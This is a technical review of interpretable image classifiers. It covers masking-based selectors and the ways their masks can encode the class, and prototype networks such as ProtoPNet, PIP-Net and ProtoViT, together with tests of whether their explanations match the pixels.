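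$$\nabla_\beta\,\mathbb{E}_s[\ell(s)]=\mathbb{E}_s\big[\ell(s)\,\nabla_\beta \log q_{\text{sel}}(s\mid x;\beta)\big]$$

This needs the gradient of the probabilities but not of the mask. The estimates are noisy, and *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes INVASE, a system of this type, as slow to train. Another early system, L2X, draws random numbers that lie close to 0 or 1 but vary smoothly with the weights. Its users have to fix the number of visible features in advance. The straight-through method computes the prediction with a hard mask of zeros and ones, but updates the selector with the gradient of a soft mask, whose values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Some systems use the soft mask for the prediction too.

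### Early and late masking

It matters a great deal where in the calculation the hiding takes place. Many attention-based networks run the backbone on the whole image and then mask the cells of the final feature grid. This is late masking, and early masking reverses the order:

$$z_{\text{late}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,h_i(x)\qquad\qquad z_{\text{early}}=f\big(m(x,s)\big)$$

With late masking, each visible feature vector $h_i(x)$ may already contain information from the hidden cells, because its receptive field can cover the whole photograph.

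Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, compared early and late masking on Waterbirds, a dataset of CUB birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a network can do well by classifying the background. Accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, is therefore the most important measure. With correct outlines of the birds as masks, early masking reached 97.2% on the worst group and late masking 84.0%.

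Information also spreads between the parts of one animal. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026), simple classifiers predicted attributes such as the colour of a bird's head from the features of a single part. With late masking, features from the wing predicted these attributes almost as well as features from the head. Some of that accuracy is legitimate, because the appearance of heads and wings is correlated in real species, so the paper uses early masking as the comparison. With early masking, the features of each part were much more specific to that part.

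### Spatial Attention Noise Masking

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, use early masking with a soft mask $M$. A U-Net, a network design common in image segmentation, produces the mask, and random noise fills the hidden regions:

$$x_{\text{masked}}=M\odot x+(1-M)\odot N$$

The noise $N$ has the same mean and standard deviation as the image. A ResNet-18 then classifies both the masked and the original image, so the system gives two predictions.

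Training minimises the sum of five equally weighted losses. Two are the ordinary classification losses for the two predictions. A third penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, which makes the mask smooth, and a fourth penalises differences between the ResNet's features for the masked and the original image. The fifth replaces the simple size penalty and compares the distribution of mask values with Beta(0.2, 0.5), a target distribution with a mean of about 0.29 and most of its mass near 0 and 1. This target discourages the selector from dimming the whole image evenly, which would satisfy a plain penalty on the sum of the mask.

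The table gives the share of images that each version classified correctly. The last three datasets contain medical scans.

| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-18 | New system, original image | New system, masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.5% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.2% | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| Lung CT | 72.0% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Brain MRI | 88.2% | 87.1% | 86.0% |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |

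Masking lowers accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. But the masks also keep much of each image. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, their average value was about 0.5, well above the target's mean. In the ultrasound scans, the black background largely satisfied the target by itself, so the masks often kept the whole centre of the scan. When Formby and colleagues removed the sparsity loss on CIFAR-100, accuracy on masked images rose to 74.9% and the masks became almost uniformly white.

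One test of misleading backgrounds used objects cut out of ImageNet photographs and pasted onto ten scenes, such as a beach and a forest. The masked prediction was right for 60.0% of these images, compared with 57.2% for the ordinary network, which labelled a jay on a beach as a sea lion. When the new system was given the unmasked image, it scored 57.3%, about the same as the ordinary network. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, all three versions got about 2% right.

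### Inherently faithful attention maps

iFAM, a system by Aniraj and colleagues, uses hard masks and two vision transformers. The first divides the image into $K$ foreground parts and a background, guided only by class labels and general assumptions about the shape of parts. Its training favours assigning as much of the image as possible to the background, though it has no explicit size penalty. iFAM merges the foreground parts into one mask and passes it to the second transformer, which starts again from the original patches. In every layer, this transformer computes a raw score for each pair of patches and adds minus infinity to the score if either patch is hidden. The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. Any pair with a hidden patch gets a weight of exactly zero, so nothing passes from a hidden patch to a visible one. The straight-through method carries the training signal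 back to the first transformer.

Aniraj and colleagues tested iFAM on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs. In MetaShift's training photographs, the cats are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors, but all the test photographs are indoors. They also trained iFAM on the 200 species of CUB and tested it on the same birds with new backgrounds. In the table, both masking systems use four parts, and all the networks build on the same pretrained transformer.

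| Test | No mask, fine-tuned | Late, soft masks | iFAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift, worst group | 76.8% | 75.5% | 88.6% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 95.8% | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| CUB, original backgrounds | 91.6% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| CUB birds, new backgrounds | 68.4% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The gain on the 200 species is large, but accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by 1.5 points. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, replacing a background from the same class with one from a random class lowered iFAM's accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 6.0 for the pretrained transformer without masks. Most of the benefit seems to come from masking early rather than from making the masks hard. With soft masks in the second stage, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on the birds with new backgrounds and by 2.3 points on MetaShift's worst group.

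iFAM's accuracy is sensitive to the choice of $K$. With eight parts on MetaShift, its accuracy on the worst group dropped to 78.8%, below the 83.6% of the late-masking system with the same number of parts. One of iFAM's eight parts covered indoor objects, which appear with cats in the training data. The mask correctly showed that these objects had reached the predictor, so a person could find the problem and delete that part, which raised the accuracy to 81.7%. The researchers chose which part to delete by trying each one on the evaluation images, so this gain may be somewhat optimistic.

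### What hiding guarantees

A hard, early mask guarantees that, once the mask is fixed, the values of the hidden pixels cannot influence the predictor. If two photographs have the same mask and agree on every visible patch, the predictor must give them the same class.

For a soft mask this is only approximately true. Suppose Formby and colleagues' system gives a patch of 100 × 100 pixels a mask value of 0.1, and the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. If the patch is one standard deviation brighter than the rest of the image, its average after masking is still 0.1 standard deviations higher. The noise in that average is only $0.9/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.009$ standard deviations, so the predictor could easily detect the difference. The noise also reveals the mean and standard deviation of the whole image, including the hidden part.

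Formby and colleagues describe their explanations as *sufficient*, meaning that the predictor can reach its answer from the visible region alone. They don't claim that the mask shows everything that contributed to the decision on the original image. A photograph may contain several sufficient regions. If a bird's head and its wing would each identify the species, a mask that shows only the head doesn't mean the wing is irrelevant. If the predictor assigns the masked and original images different classes, that is a sign that the hidden part mattered.

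### How a mask can encode the class

The guarantee holds for a fixed mask, but the selector computes the mask from the whole image. A hidden pixel can therefore change the mask and, through it, the prediction. Treating the mask as fixed is much like treating the weights of a B-cos network as fixed.

A selector might classify cats and dogs correctly 95% of the time, then show a square of 16 × 16 pixels in the top left corner for a cat and one in the bottom right for a dog. Both squares usually contain grass or carpet. The predictor soon learns to answer "cat" when the top left corner is visible, and it too is right 95% of the time. It receives no hidden pixels, and the visible square is sufficient for its answer, but the explanation is worthless because the grass or carpet had nothing to do with the decision.

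The training loss favors this arrangement. The square covers about 0.5% of a 224 × 224 photograph, while a mask that showed the animal's face might need to cover 10%. If both masks allow equally good predictions, the square has the lower loss for any $\lambda$ above zero.

Jethani and colleagues proved a general version. If the image determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution of the joint objective shows at most one pixel, and the predictor can infer the class from that pixel's position. They also trained L2X to classify handwritten digits from a single visible pixel, and it was right 96.0% of the time. A separate predictor that couldn't use this position code was right 11.4% of the time on the same pixels, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

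The code can also be in the mask's outline, as *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows, or in the choice of what to display. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes photographs of boats and islands in which sea and sky are equally common in both classes. If the selector shows the sea for boats and the sky for islands, the predictor can tell the two classes apart perfectly. This case is harder to notice than the corners because a patch of sea looks like a plausible reason to say "boat".

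*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) turned the idea into a definition. An explanation encodes the class if, for some visible content, knowing that the selector chose this region adds information about the class beyond what the content provides. In the example with the corners, a patch of grass in the top left gives a 50% chance of a cat, and knowing that the selector chose that patch raises the chance to 95%.

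### Remedies

As a remedy, Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X, which trains the predictor separately on random masks that show or hide each pixel with equal probability. These masks contain no information about the class, so the predictor can't learn to infer the class from which pixels are shown. The selector then has to find regions that are informative to this predictor. They also propose EVAL-X, which tests any selector by having a predictor trained on random masks classify the regions it chooses. On the handwritten digits, REAL-X's accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% under this test.

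L2X's accuracy at detecting an enlarged heart on chest X-rays fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, barely better than chance. Two radiologists ranked the regions chosen by four systems on 50 X-rays, and REAL-X came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08. The drawback, as Ellinson and colleagues point out, is that the predictor has to handle every possible mask, and the number of masks grows exponentially with the number of features.

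Random masks don't solve the problem completely when regions have to be small. Puli and colleagues give an example with three coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is heads, the label matches $a$ with 90% probability, and otherwise it matches $b$ with 90% probability. A selector that may show only one coin can look at $c$ and show whichever of the other two matters. This choice encodes the value of $c$, which the user never sees. Its average log-probability under EVAL-X is −0.44, which is better than the −0.69 for a selector that always shows $c$ and encodes nothing. REAL-X trains its selector on the same score, so a high size penalty could lead it to the same choice. Puli and colleagues proved that the best possible EVAL-X score rules out encoding, but a limit on size can make that score unattainable. Their measure, STRIPE-X, adds a penalty for the extra information in the selection.

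EVAL-X can also fail on real data. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), ten-token explanations of film reviews reached 83.7% accuracy on the test even though they were built to encode the predicted label.

Ellinson and colleagues keep the joint training and try to hide the mask from the predictor. Their system fills the hidden features with random values drawn from the data. If the filled-in input looked exactly like real data, the predictor couldn't detect which features were hidden. That would require values that fit the visible features. Such values are hard to produce, so in practice they draw each feature independently. This worked in their experiments, which mostly used tables of data. In a photograph, however, independently drawn pixels look like static, so a network can easily detect the edge of the hidden region.

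Wäldchen and colleagues instead add a second selector that tries to make the predictor give the wrong class. For a photograph of a cat, this selector would show the bottom right corner. The predictor may answer "don't know", and it must stop relying on the corners to avoid being fooled. The two error rates give a lower bound on how informative the visible regions are. The proofs cover two classes, and the experiments used small datasets.

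### Whether the recent systems are protected

Neither of the two recent vision systems fully rules out encoding. Formby and colleagues train the selector and the predictor jointly, and their noise leaves the mask easy to detect. Some of their losses discourage a crude code. The target distribution penalises a mask that shows only one tiny corner, and the predictor has to reproduce the original image's features as well as its class. But the position and outline of a large, smooth mask can still carry information.

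iFAM blocks the hidden values completely, but its second transformer can still tell which patches are visible. The first transformer also learns to classify the image, so it has the information that a code would need. Aniraj and colleagues mention the danger of encoding in earlier systems. Their own training randomly drops some of the parts, which makes the mask a less reliable signal, though far less thoroughly than REAL-X's random masks. The same parts also serve all classes, which limits the shapes available for a code.

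The results on new backgrounds give some further reassurance, because accuracy should have collapsed if the selector had identified the species from the background and encoded it in the mask. But the selector could still have recognised the species from the bird and encoded it in the mask's outline. A user would then see the right bird without knowing whether the classifier had relied on its plumage or on the shape of the mask. Running EVAL-X on the chosen regions would help to distinguish these possibilities, but neither paper reports such a test.

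## Classifiers that compare image parts with stored examples

A mask shows which part of a photograph reached the classifier, but not why that part counts as evidence for one species rather than another. Prototype networks add a comparison with stored feature vectors called prototypes, which usually come from training images, and score a new image by how closely its parts match them. The user sees the part of the new image, the training image with the matching part, and a similarity score. The best-known network of this kind is ProtoPNet, the bird classifier that Rudin helped to develop and used as her example of interpretable vision.

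### How ProtoPNet scores an image

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, placed a layer of prototypes between an ordinary backbone and the final weighted sum. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the backbone produces a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each with a feature vector $z$ of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each of the 200 species in CUB gets ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 vectors $p_j$ of the same length as $z$. The network then takes four steps:

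1. It computes the squared distance $d^2=\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$ between every prototype and every cell.
2. It turns each distance into a similarity, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
3. For each prototype it keeps only the highest similarity in the grid, $g_j$.
4. It adds these up for each class with learned weights, $y^c=\sum_j w_{cj}\,g_j$, and the result is the logit.

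Suppose a class has two prototypes, a head and a wing, and the closest cells in a new photograph are at squared distances of 0.25 and 4 from them. The similarities are $\log(1.25/0.25)\approx 1.61$ and $\log(5/4)\approx 0.22$. If both weights are 1, the class score is 1.83, and nearly 90% of it comes from the head.

The formula strongly favours near-exact matches. In one of the paper's examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker gets a similarity of 6.499 and its wing 4.392, which correspond to squared distances of only about 0.0015 and 0.0125. Because only the best match counts, a second wing in the picture adds nothing to the score.

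### Training and projection

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. It minimises the usual classification loss plus weighted versions of two further terms:

$$\text{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{j:\,p_j\in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z\in f(x_i)}\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$$

$$\text{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{j:\,p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z\in f(x_i)}\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$$

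Here $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes that belong to the correct class of image $x_i$, and $f(x_i)$ is the image's grid of feature vectors. The clustering loss is small if every training image has at least one cell close to a prototype of its own class. The separation loss is strongly negative if all cells of each image are far from the prototypes of other classes. During this stage the final weights stay at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, so a match with another class's prototype lowers the class's score.

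The second stage is projection. It replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from any training image of the same class:

$$p_j\leftarrow\arg\min_{z\in\mathcal Z_j}\lVert z-p_j\rVert$$

where $\mathcal Z_j$ contains every cell of every training image of that class. Until then a prototype is just a list of numbers that the optimiser arrived at. Afterwards it is the feature vector of a real patch, and the software can display the photograph it came from. To mark the patch, the software enlarges the prototype's similarity map for that photograph and draws the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of values, although the vector may depend on pixels far outside the rectangle.

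Projection could change the predictions, since it moves the prototypes after training has tuned them. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays correct if no prototype moves far and the two highest logits differ by at least $2m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$, where $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, limits the movement. The guarantee is weaker than it looks. The product inside the logarithm is always above 2, so with ten prototypes per class the gap has to exceed $20\log 2$, or about 13.9. The proof also assumes that the prototypes of other classes have a weight of zero, while the real weights are still −0.5 at the first projection. In practice, the effect of projection depends on whether the first stage has already pulled the prototypes close to real patches.

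The last stage trains the final weights and leaves the backbone and prototypes fixed, so it can raise accuracy without changing what any similarity score means. Chen and colleagues wanted few explanations of the form "this is species A because it doesn't look like species B", so they added a penalty on the weights' absolute size that pushes the negative ones towards zero.

### The case for prototypes

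People often justify a classification by pointing to a known case. A radiologist compares a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours, and a birdwatcher says that the head looks like that of a clay-coloured sparrow. Chen and colleagues designed ProtoPNet to give reasons of this form. They also argue that its explanations are faithful, because the similarity scores they show are the ones the last layer adds up. An ordinary convolutional network does not use prototypes to reach its decision, even if someone searches for the training patches that activate a filter most strongly and calls them prototypes.

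Prototypes also address Rudin's complaint about the matching husky and flute maps. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the head prototypes for that species and for Brewer's sparrow both point to the bird's head. Heat maps of these two explanations would be hard to tell apart, but ProtoPNet also shows two different stored heads, with similarities of 3.954 and 1.447.

The argument about faithfulness is sound for the last step, but the comparison with a radiologist is less secure, because it holds only if two patches with similar feature vectors also look similar to a person in the way that matters.

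On birds, ProtoPNet lost a moderate amount of accuracy. With ResNet-34, it classified 79.2% of cropped CUB photographs correctly, compared with 82.3% for the ordinary network. The largest loss among six backbones was 3.5 points, and with the two oldest, VGG-16 and VGG-19, the prototype version was more accurate. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy but required three times as many prototypes. These results depend on cropping the photographs using boxes that people drew around the birds. On full photographs, the accuracy of the VGG-19 version fell from 78.0% to 72.7%.

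Medical results look similar. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) reports that Gen-ProtoPNet, a later version of ProtoPNet, reached 87.27% accuracy, against 88.54% for the baseline, and did better than the original ProtoPNet on the same problem. The 1.3-point gap is small, but overall accuracy doesn't show which patients the additional errors affect.

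### ProtoTree: a sequence of questions

A complete explanation of one ProtoPNet prediction on CUB contains 2,000 similarities, more than anyone will read. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, instead arranged the prototypes in a binary decision tree, with one prototype at each node. If the closest cell is at distance $d$ from the prototype, the image goes right with probability $e^{-d}$ and left with probability $1-e^{-d}$.

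The two matches from the earlier example have distances of 0.5 and 2, so the probabilities of going right are 0.61 and 0.14. Suppose the wing node is the right-hand child of the head node. The leaf for "head and wing both present" then gets a weight of $0.61\times0.14\approx0.08$, and the leaf for "head present, wing absent" gets about 0.52. The remaining 0.39 goes left at the first node. Each leaf $\ell$ stores a probability distribution over the species, $\sigma(c_\ell)$, and the prediction is their weighted average:

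$$\hat y=\sum_\ell \pi_\ell\,\sigma(c_\ell)$$

where $\pi_\ell$ is the weight of the leaf. The left branches let the tree use the absence of a part as evidence. One tree recognised a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the lack of a black stripe near the eye.

For CUB, the tree started with 511 prototypes. Many leaves gave almost the same probability to every species, and removing them left about 202 prototypes. Projection happened once, after training. By then the prototypes were on average only 0.002 away from the nearest real patch, and accuracy stayed at 82.2%. Users don't need the weighted average, because following only the path to the most probable leaf gave the same answer for 99.9% of the test images. This path had 8.3 nodes on average and never more than nine. An ensemble of five trees reached 87.2% accuracy with about 1,000 prototypes.

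ProtoTree's lead of three points over ProtoPNet is hard to interpret because ProtoTree used a larger backbone, ResNet-50, pretrained on a big collection of plant and animal photographs, whereas ProtoPNet's was pretrained on ImageNet. A node near the top of the tree must divide 200 species into two groups using a single patch, and Nauta and colleagues found that such prototypes were sometimes harder to understand than those further down. Other nodes relied on the background, which is easy to spot when the path through the tree is short. One used a green leaf to tell grey catbirds from black terns, which mostly appear against sky or water in the training photographs.

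### PIP-Net: shared prototypes and a scoring sheet

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, traced a different problem to the training losses. They describe a toy dataset of drawings in which children are happy if there is a sun or a dog. ProtoPNet's clustering loss only requires that images of the same class come close to the same prototypes, so one prototype could stand for both the sun and the dog. The classifier would be accurate, but people would not understand why a dog and a sun count as similar.

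PIP-Net therefore learns which patches belong together before it learns any classes. At each cell, a softmax turns the feature vector into probabilities over the prototypes, so that ideally each patch belongs to exactly one. The training software makes two altered versions of the same photograph, for example with different colours, and compares the probabilities $z'$ and $z''$ for the same patch:

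$$L_A=-\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\big(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\big)$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid. If both versions assign a patch to one prototype with certainty, the dot product is 1 and the loss is 0. If both give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two prototypes, the dot product is 0.82 and the loss about 0.2. The network could also reach zero by assigning every patch to the same prototype, so a second loss requires each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch of images.

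After this pretraining, PIP-Net learns the classes. It takes the highest probability of each prototype in the grid and multiplies it by a weight that can't be negative, so finding a part in the image can raise a class's score but never lower it. Classes can share prototypes, and training pushes most weights to zero. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional backbone, PIP-Net classified 84.3% of the CUB images correctly using 495 prototypes. A typical image contained about ten relevant prototypes, four of them for the predicted species.

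If no known part is present, all class scores stay near zero, and the classifier can leave the image unclassified. Nauta and colleagues tested this with a version trained on cats and dogs. They set its thresholds to accept 95% of the pet photographs, and it then accepted only 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. PIP-Net's scoring sheet is limited because it records whether a part is present but not how often it occurs. On photographs of 158 more varied ImageNet classes, PIP-Net's accuracy also fell further below that of an ordinary ConvNeXt, at 85% against 91%.

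Researchers have since used PIP-Net on X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, where they corrected some biases by switching off individual prototypes.

### ProtoViT: prototypes made of several pieces

A vision transformer produces one feature vector, or token, for each patch of the image. A single-token prototype covers only one patch, and a fixed rectangle of tokens fits badly when a bird turns its head or spreads a wing. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits each prototype into $K$ pieces that can move separately.

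The network ProtoViT first pairs the prototype piece and image token with the highest cosine similarity. It removes both, looks for the next best pair among the tokens near the last match, and repeats this until every piece has a token. A learned switch for each piece can exclude it from the prototype, and the network rescales the sum of the similarities to make up for excluded pieces. If one of four pieces is excluded and the others have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is $\tfrac43\times2.4=3.2$. Before the comparison, ProtoViT subtracts a token that summarises the whole image from each of the other tokens. This raised accuracy substantially, but it makes every vector in the comparison depend on the entire photograph.

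Ma and colleagues keep the projection step in ProtoViT. They criticise earlier prototype transformers for leaving it out, which one did because projection had lowered its accuracy. They argue that a prototype without projection is an arbitrary vector with no clear meaning. The nearest training patch can still be displayed, but it may be far from the prototype, so it doesn't show what the network compared the image with.

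### ProtoQuant and OPAL

Two systems from 2026 simplify the training. ProtoQuant learns prototypes on top of a frozen backbone, while OPAL trains the backbone to fit fixed prototypes.

In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) freeze the backbone of a trained classifier and learn a codebook of vectors, called codes, usually with about ten times as many codes as classes. They assign each feature vector from the training images to the code with the highest cosine similarity, then move each code towards the vectors assigned to it. This step needs no labels. A second step learns non-negative weights from the codes to the classes, much as in PIP-Net. Freezing the backbone almost halves the training time per pass through the data.

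The accuracy is close to that of ordinary networks, but it depends on having many prototypes. With ConvNeXt-Tiny on CUB, Janusz and colleagues got 87.8% with the full codebook. When they kept only the ten prototypes with the highest weights for each class, accuracy dropped to 67.2%. Further training brought the smaller version back to 86.1%, so short explanations are possible, but removing prototypes while the backbone is frozen lowers accuracy.

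Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, give each class five output channels and call these channels its prototypes. A learned layer turns the backbone's features into 1,000 channels for CUB. A softmax at each cell makes the channels compete, and the network keeps the highest value $s_k$ of each channel. It scales these values to a vector $z$ of length 1 and computes each logit as the negative distance to a fixed vector $a_c$, which has equal entries for the five channels of class $c$ and zeros elsewhere. Since both vectors have length 1,

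$$\lVert z-a_c\rVert^2=2-2\,z^\top a_c$$

so the predicted class is simply the one whose five channel values have the largest sum.

Because the prototypes can't move, OPAL needs no clustering loss, separation loss or separate stages. It still needs the softmax, which makes the channels compete. On a scale from 0% (all five prototypes of a class point to different cells) to 100% (all five point to the same cell), OPAL scored 1.7% on CUB with the softmax and 77.3% without it.

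OPAL has no projection step either, and its prototypes don't store anything from a training image. The example patches a user sees come from other photographs and activate the same channel. This is close to the practice that Chen and colleagues rejected, although OPAL does use the channel values in its decision. PIP-Net's prototypes work the same way. ProtoQuant is somewhere in between, because its training loss pulls each code towards the average of many real feature vectors, but a code need not equal any of them.

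Projection shows where a prototype came from, but a person may still be unable to tell what it stands for. Nauta and colleagues checked how often a prototype's ten best matches contained the same annotated part of a bird. The average was 46% for ProtoPNet, which uses projection, and 93% for PIP-Net, which doesn't. But some of PIP-Net's advantage comes from its much finer grid. Janusz and colleagues measured only 34% for PIP-Net with the usual 7 × 7 grid and a mostly frozen backbone.

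### Comparing the accuracy figures

The table compares prototype models with ordinary networks that have the same backbone, using the figures each paper reports. DeiT-Small and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers.

| Model | Dataset | Backbone | Ordinary network | Prototype model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | CUB | ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPNet | CUB | DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
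| ProtoViT | CUB | DeiT-Small | 86.9% | 85.4% |
| ProtoQuant | CUB | DeiT-Small | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| ProtoQuant | CUB | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| OPAL | CUB | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| ProtoQuant | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 77.9% |
| ProtoQuant | ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1% | 82.9% |
| ProtoQuant | ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 80.7% | 80.1% |
| OPAL | ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 76.7% | 76.1% |

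Most losses in accuracy are below two points, even on ImageNet, which earlier prototype models handled poorly or didn't attempt. This supports Rudin's modest claim that vision models can be made somewhat interpretable with little loss of accuracy. However, the older designs can fail badly on images of things other than birds and cars. Carretero and colleagues report that ProtoTree classified only 17.5% of images correctly on a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers, where an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny reached 95.6%.

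Reported gains in accuracy need more caution than reported losses. OPAL matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of 45 combinations of backbone and dataset, and with ResNet-50 it raised accuracy on CUB from 72.6% to 80.8%. But Janusz and colleagues list an ordinary ResNet-50 at 84.5% on the same dataset. Their ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny is also 4.2 points better than the one in the OPAL paper, so PIP-Net's 84.3% with that backbone is 4.1 points below their baseline but 0.1 above OPAL's. The two groups trained their networks differently, so part of OPAL's gain may come from a weak baseline.

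## Whether a prototype match can be traced back to the pixels

Prototype networks lose little accuracy, but their explanations are useful only if they show the comparison the network made. "This looks like that" implies both that the pixels in the marked patch produced the similarity score and that the two patches match because of something a person would also recognise, such as the shape of a beak. Either claim can be false while the other is true.

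### How a grid cell becomes a patch of the photograph

ProtoPNet computes its similarities on a grid of 7 × 7 cells. To draw a heat map on a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the software maps each cell to the 32 × 32 square at the same relative position and interpolates between the values. The rectangle around the top 5% of values covers an area of at least two and a half cells. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the smooth heat map can lead non-experts to believe that the network has scored every pixel.

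This procedure ignores the receptive field. A 3 × 3 filter combines each cell with its direct neighbours. In the first layer the cells are one pixel apart, so the filter widens the receptive field by two pixels. After the network has halved the grid four times, neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart and the same filter adds 32 pixels. In VGG-16, a cell in the middle of the final 7 × 7 grid depends on a square 212 pixels wide. Cells near the edge depend on less of the photograph, and the average across all cells is 52.5% of its area. For most of the backbones in earlier prototype networks, Carmichael and colleagues put the average at 100%. In a vision transformer, a single attention layer makes every patch's vector depend on all the others.

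A pixel inside the receptive field need not have much influence, but the influential pixels don't necessarily lie under the cell. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a small counterexample. In a 3 × 3 image, the top left pixel is 1 and all others are 0. The image passes through two convolutional layers, each with a 3 × 3 filter that has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. This filter shifts values one step down and to the right, so the first layer moves the 1 to the centre. The second layer shifts it again and keeps only every second position, which leaves a 2 × 2 grid with the 1 in the bottom right. Enlarging this grid marks the bottom right of the image, although only the top left pixel could have affected that value.

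Trained networks don't have filters this odd, so the proof shows that the method can fail but not how often. The same paper also reports results for prototype networks trained on chest X-rays, where almost all the maps for the pneumonia prototypes pointed to the background of the image. Carretero and colleagues still make the assumption in their paper on OPAL, where they call the image patch at a channel's maximum "the exact evidence" for its contribution. That is true of the cell in the feature grid, but not of the pixels under it.

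### Changing only what lies outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much a match depends on pixels outside the marked patch. For each CUB test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the top 10% of values in its map. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, using projected gradient descent. This method changes the pixels in many small steps, each chosen to lower the similarity, and keeps the total change within a limit. If the match depended only on the pixels in the box, the similarity could not fall.

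The table shows the results for four networks with a ResNet-34 backbone. The box shift is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them. ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, and TesNet projects feature vectors onto prototypes instead of measuring distances.

| Network | Fall in similarity | Shift of the box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
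| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

The fall in similarity is the cleanest of these measures. Accuracy would probably drop somewhat even in a perfectly aligned network, because the other prototypes match parts of the bird outside the box, which the attack can alter. Comparing the networks is also risky, since they measure similarity on different scales. If the squared distance to a prototype doubles from 0.0015 to 0.003, ProtoPNet's logarithmic score falls by about 10%, though the vector is still nearly identical to the prototype. Sacha and colleagues think TesNet is robust mainly because of its similarity function.

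As a remedy, they propose having the network process each image twice during training, once complete and once with everything outside the box blacked out, with a loss that penalises differences between the two similarity maps. They also cover random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. Together these measures reduced ProtoPNet's fall in similarity from 23.7% to 1.7% without lowering its accuracy on unaltered photographs, but the second pass makes training about 40% slower. The random rectangles alone, which take almost no extra computation, reduced the fall to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%. The receptive field is still as large as before, so the network has only learned to rely less on the surroundings, and a different attack might still succeed.

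A low score on this benchmark can also mislead. With ProtoQuant, Janusz and colleagues measured a fall of 6.80% on a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone and only 0.07% on the transformer DeiT-Small. They attributed the smaller fall to the stability of global attention, but it could also be small if each vector in the transformer collects the same evidence from all over the bird. Such a vector would hardly change if the surroundings were altered slightly, or even if the marked patch itself were removed.

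Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, found this pattern in other transformers that explain their decisions through parts or prototypes. When they painted over a part with the mean colour, it kept 75% to 95% of its original evidence in existing models. They also used already trained networks to encode each marked region alone, with all other patches removed. Accuracy on CUB fell by 33 points for the two best models and by 82 points, almost to chance, for ProtoViT. Some of that loss may reflect unfamiliar input, but retraining the last layers on isolated regions recovered only part of the lost accuracy, so the networks seem to need information from outside the marked regions.

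### Tracing the score back to the pixels

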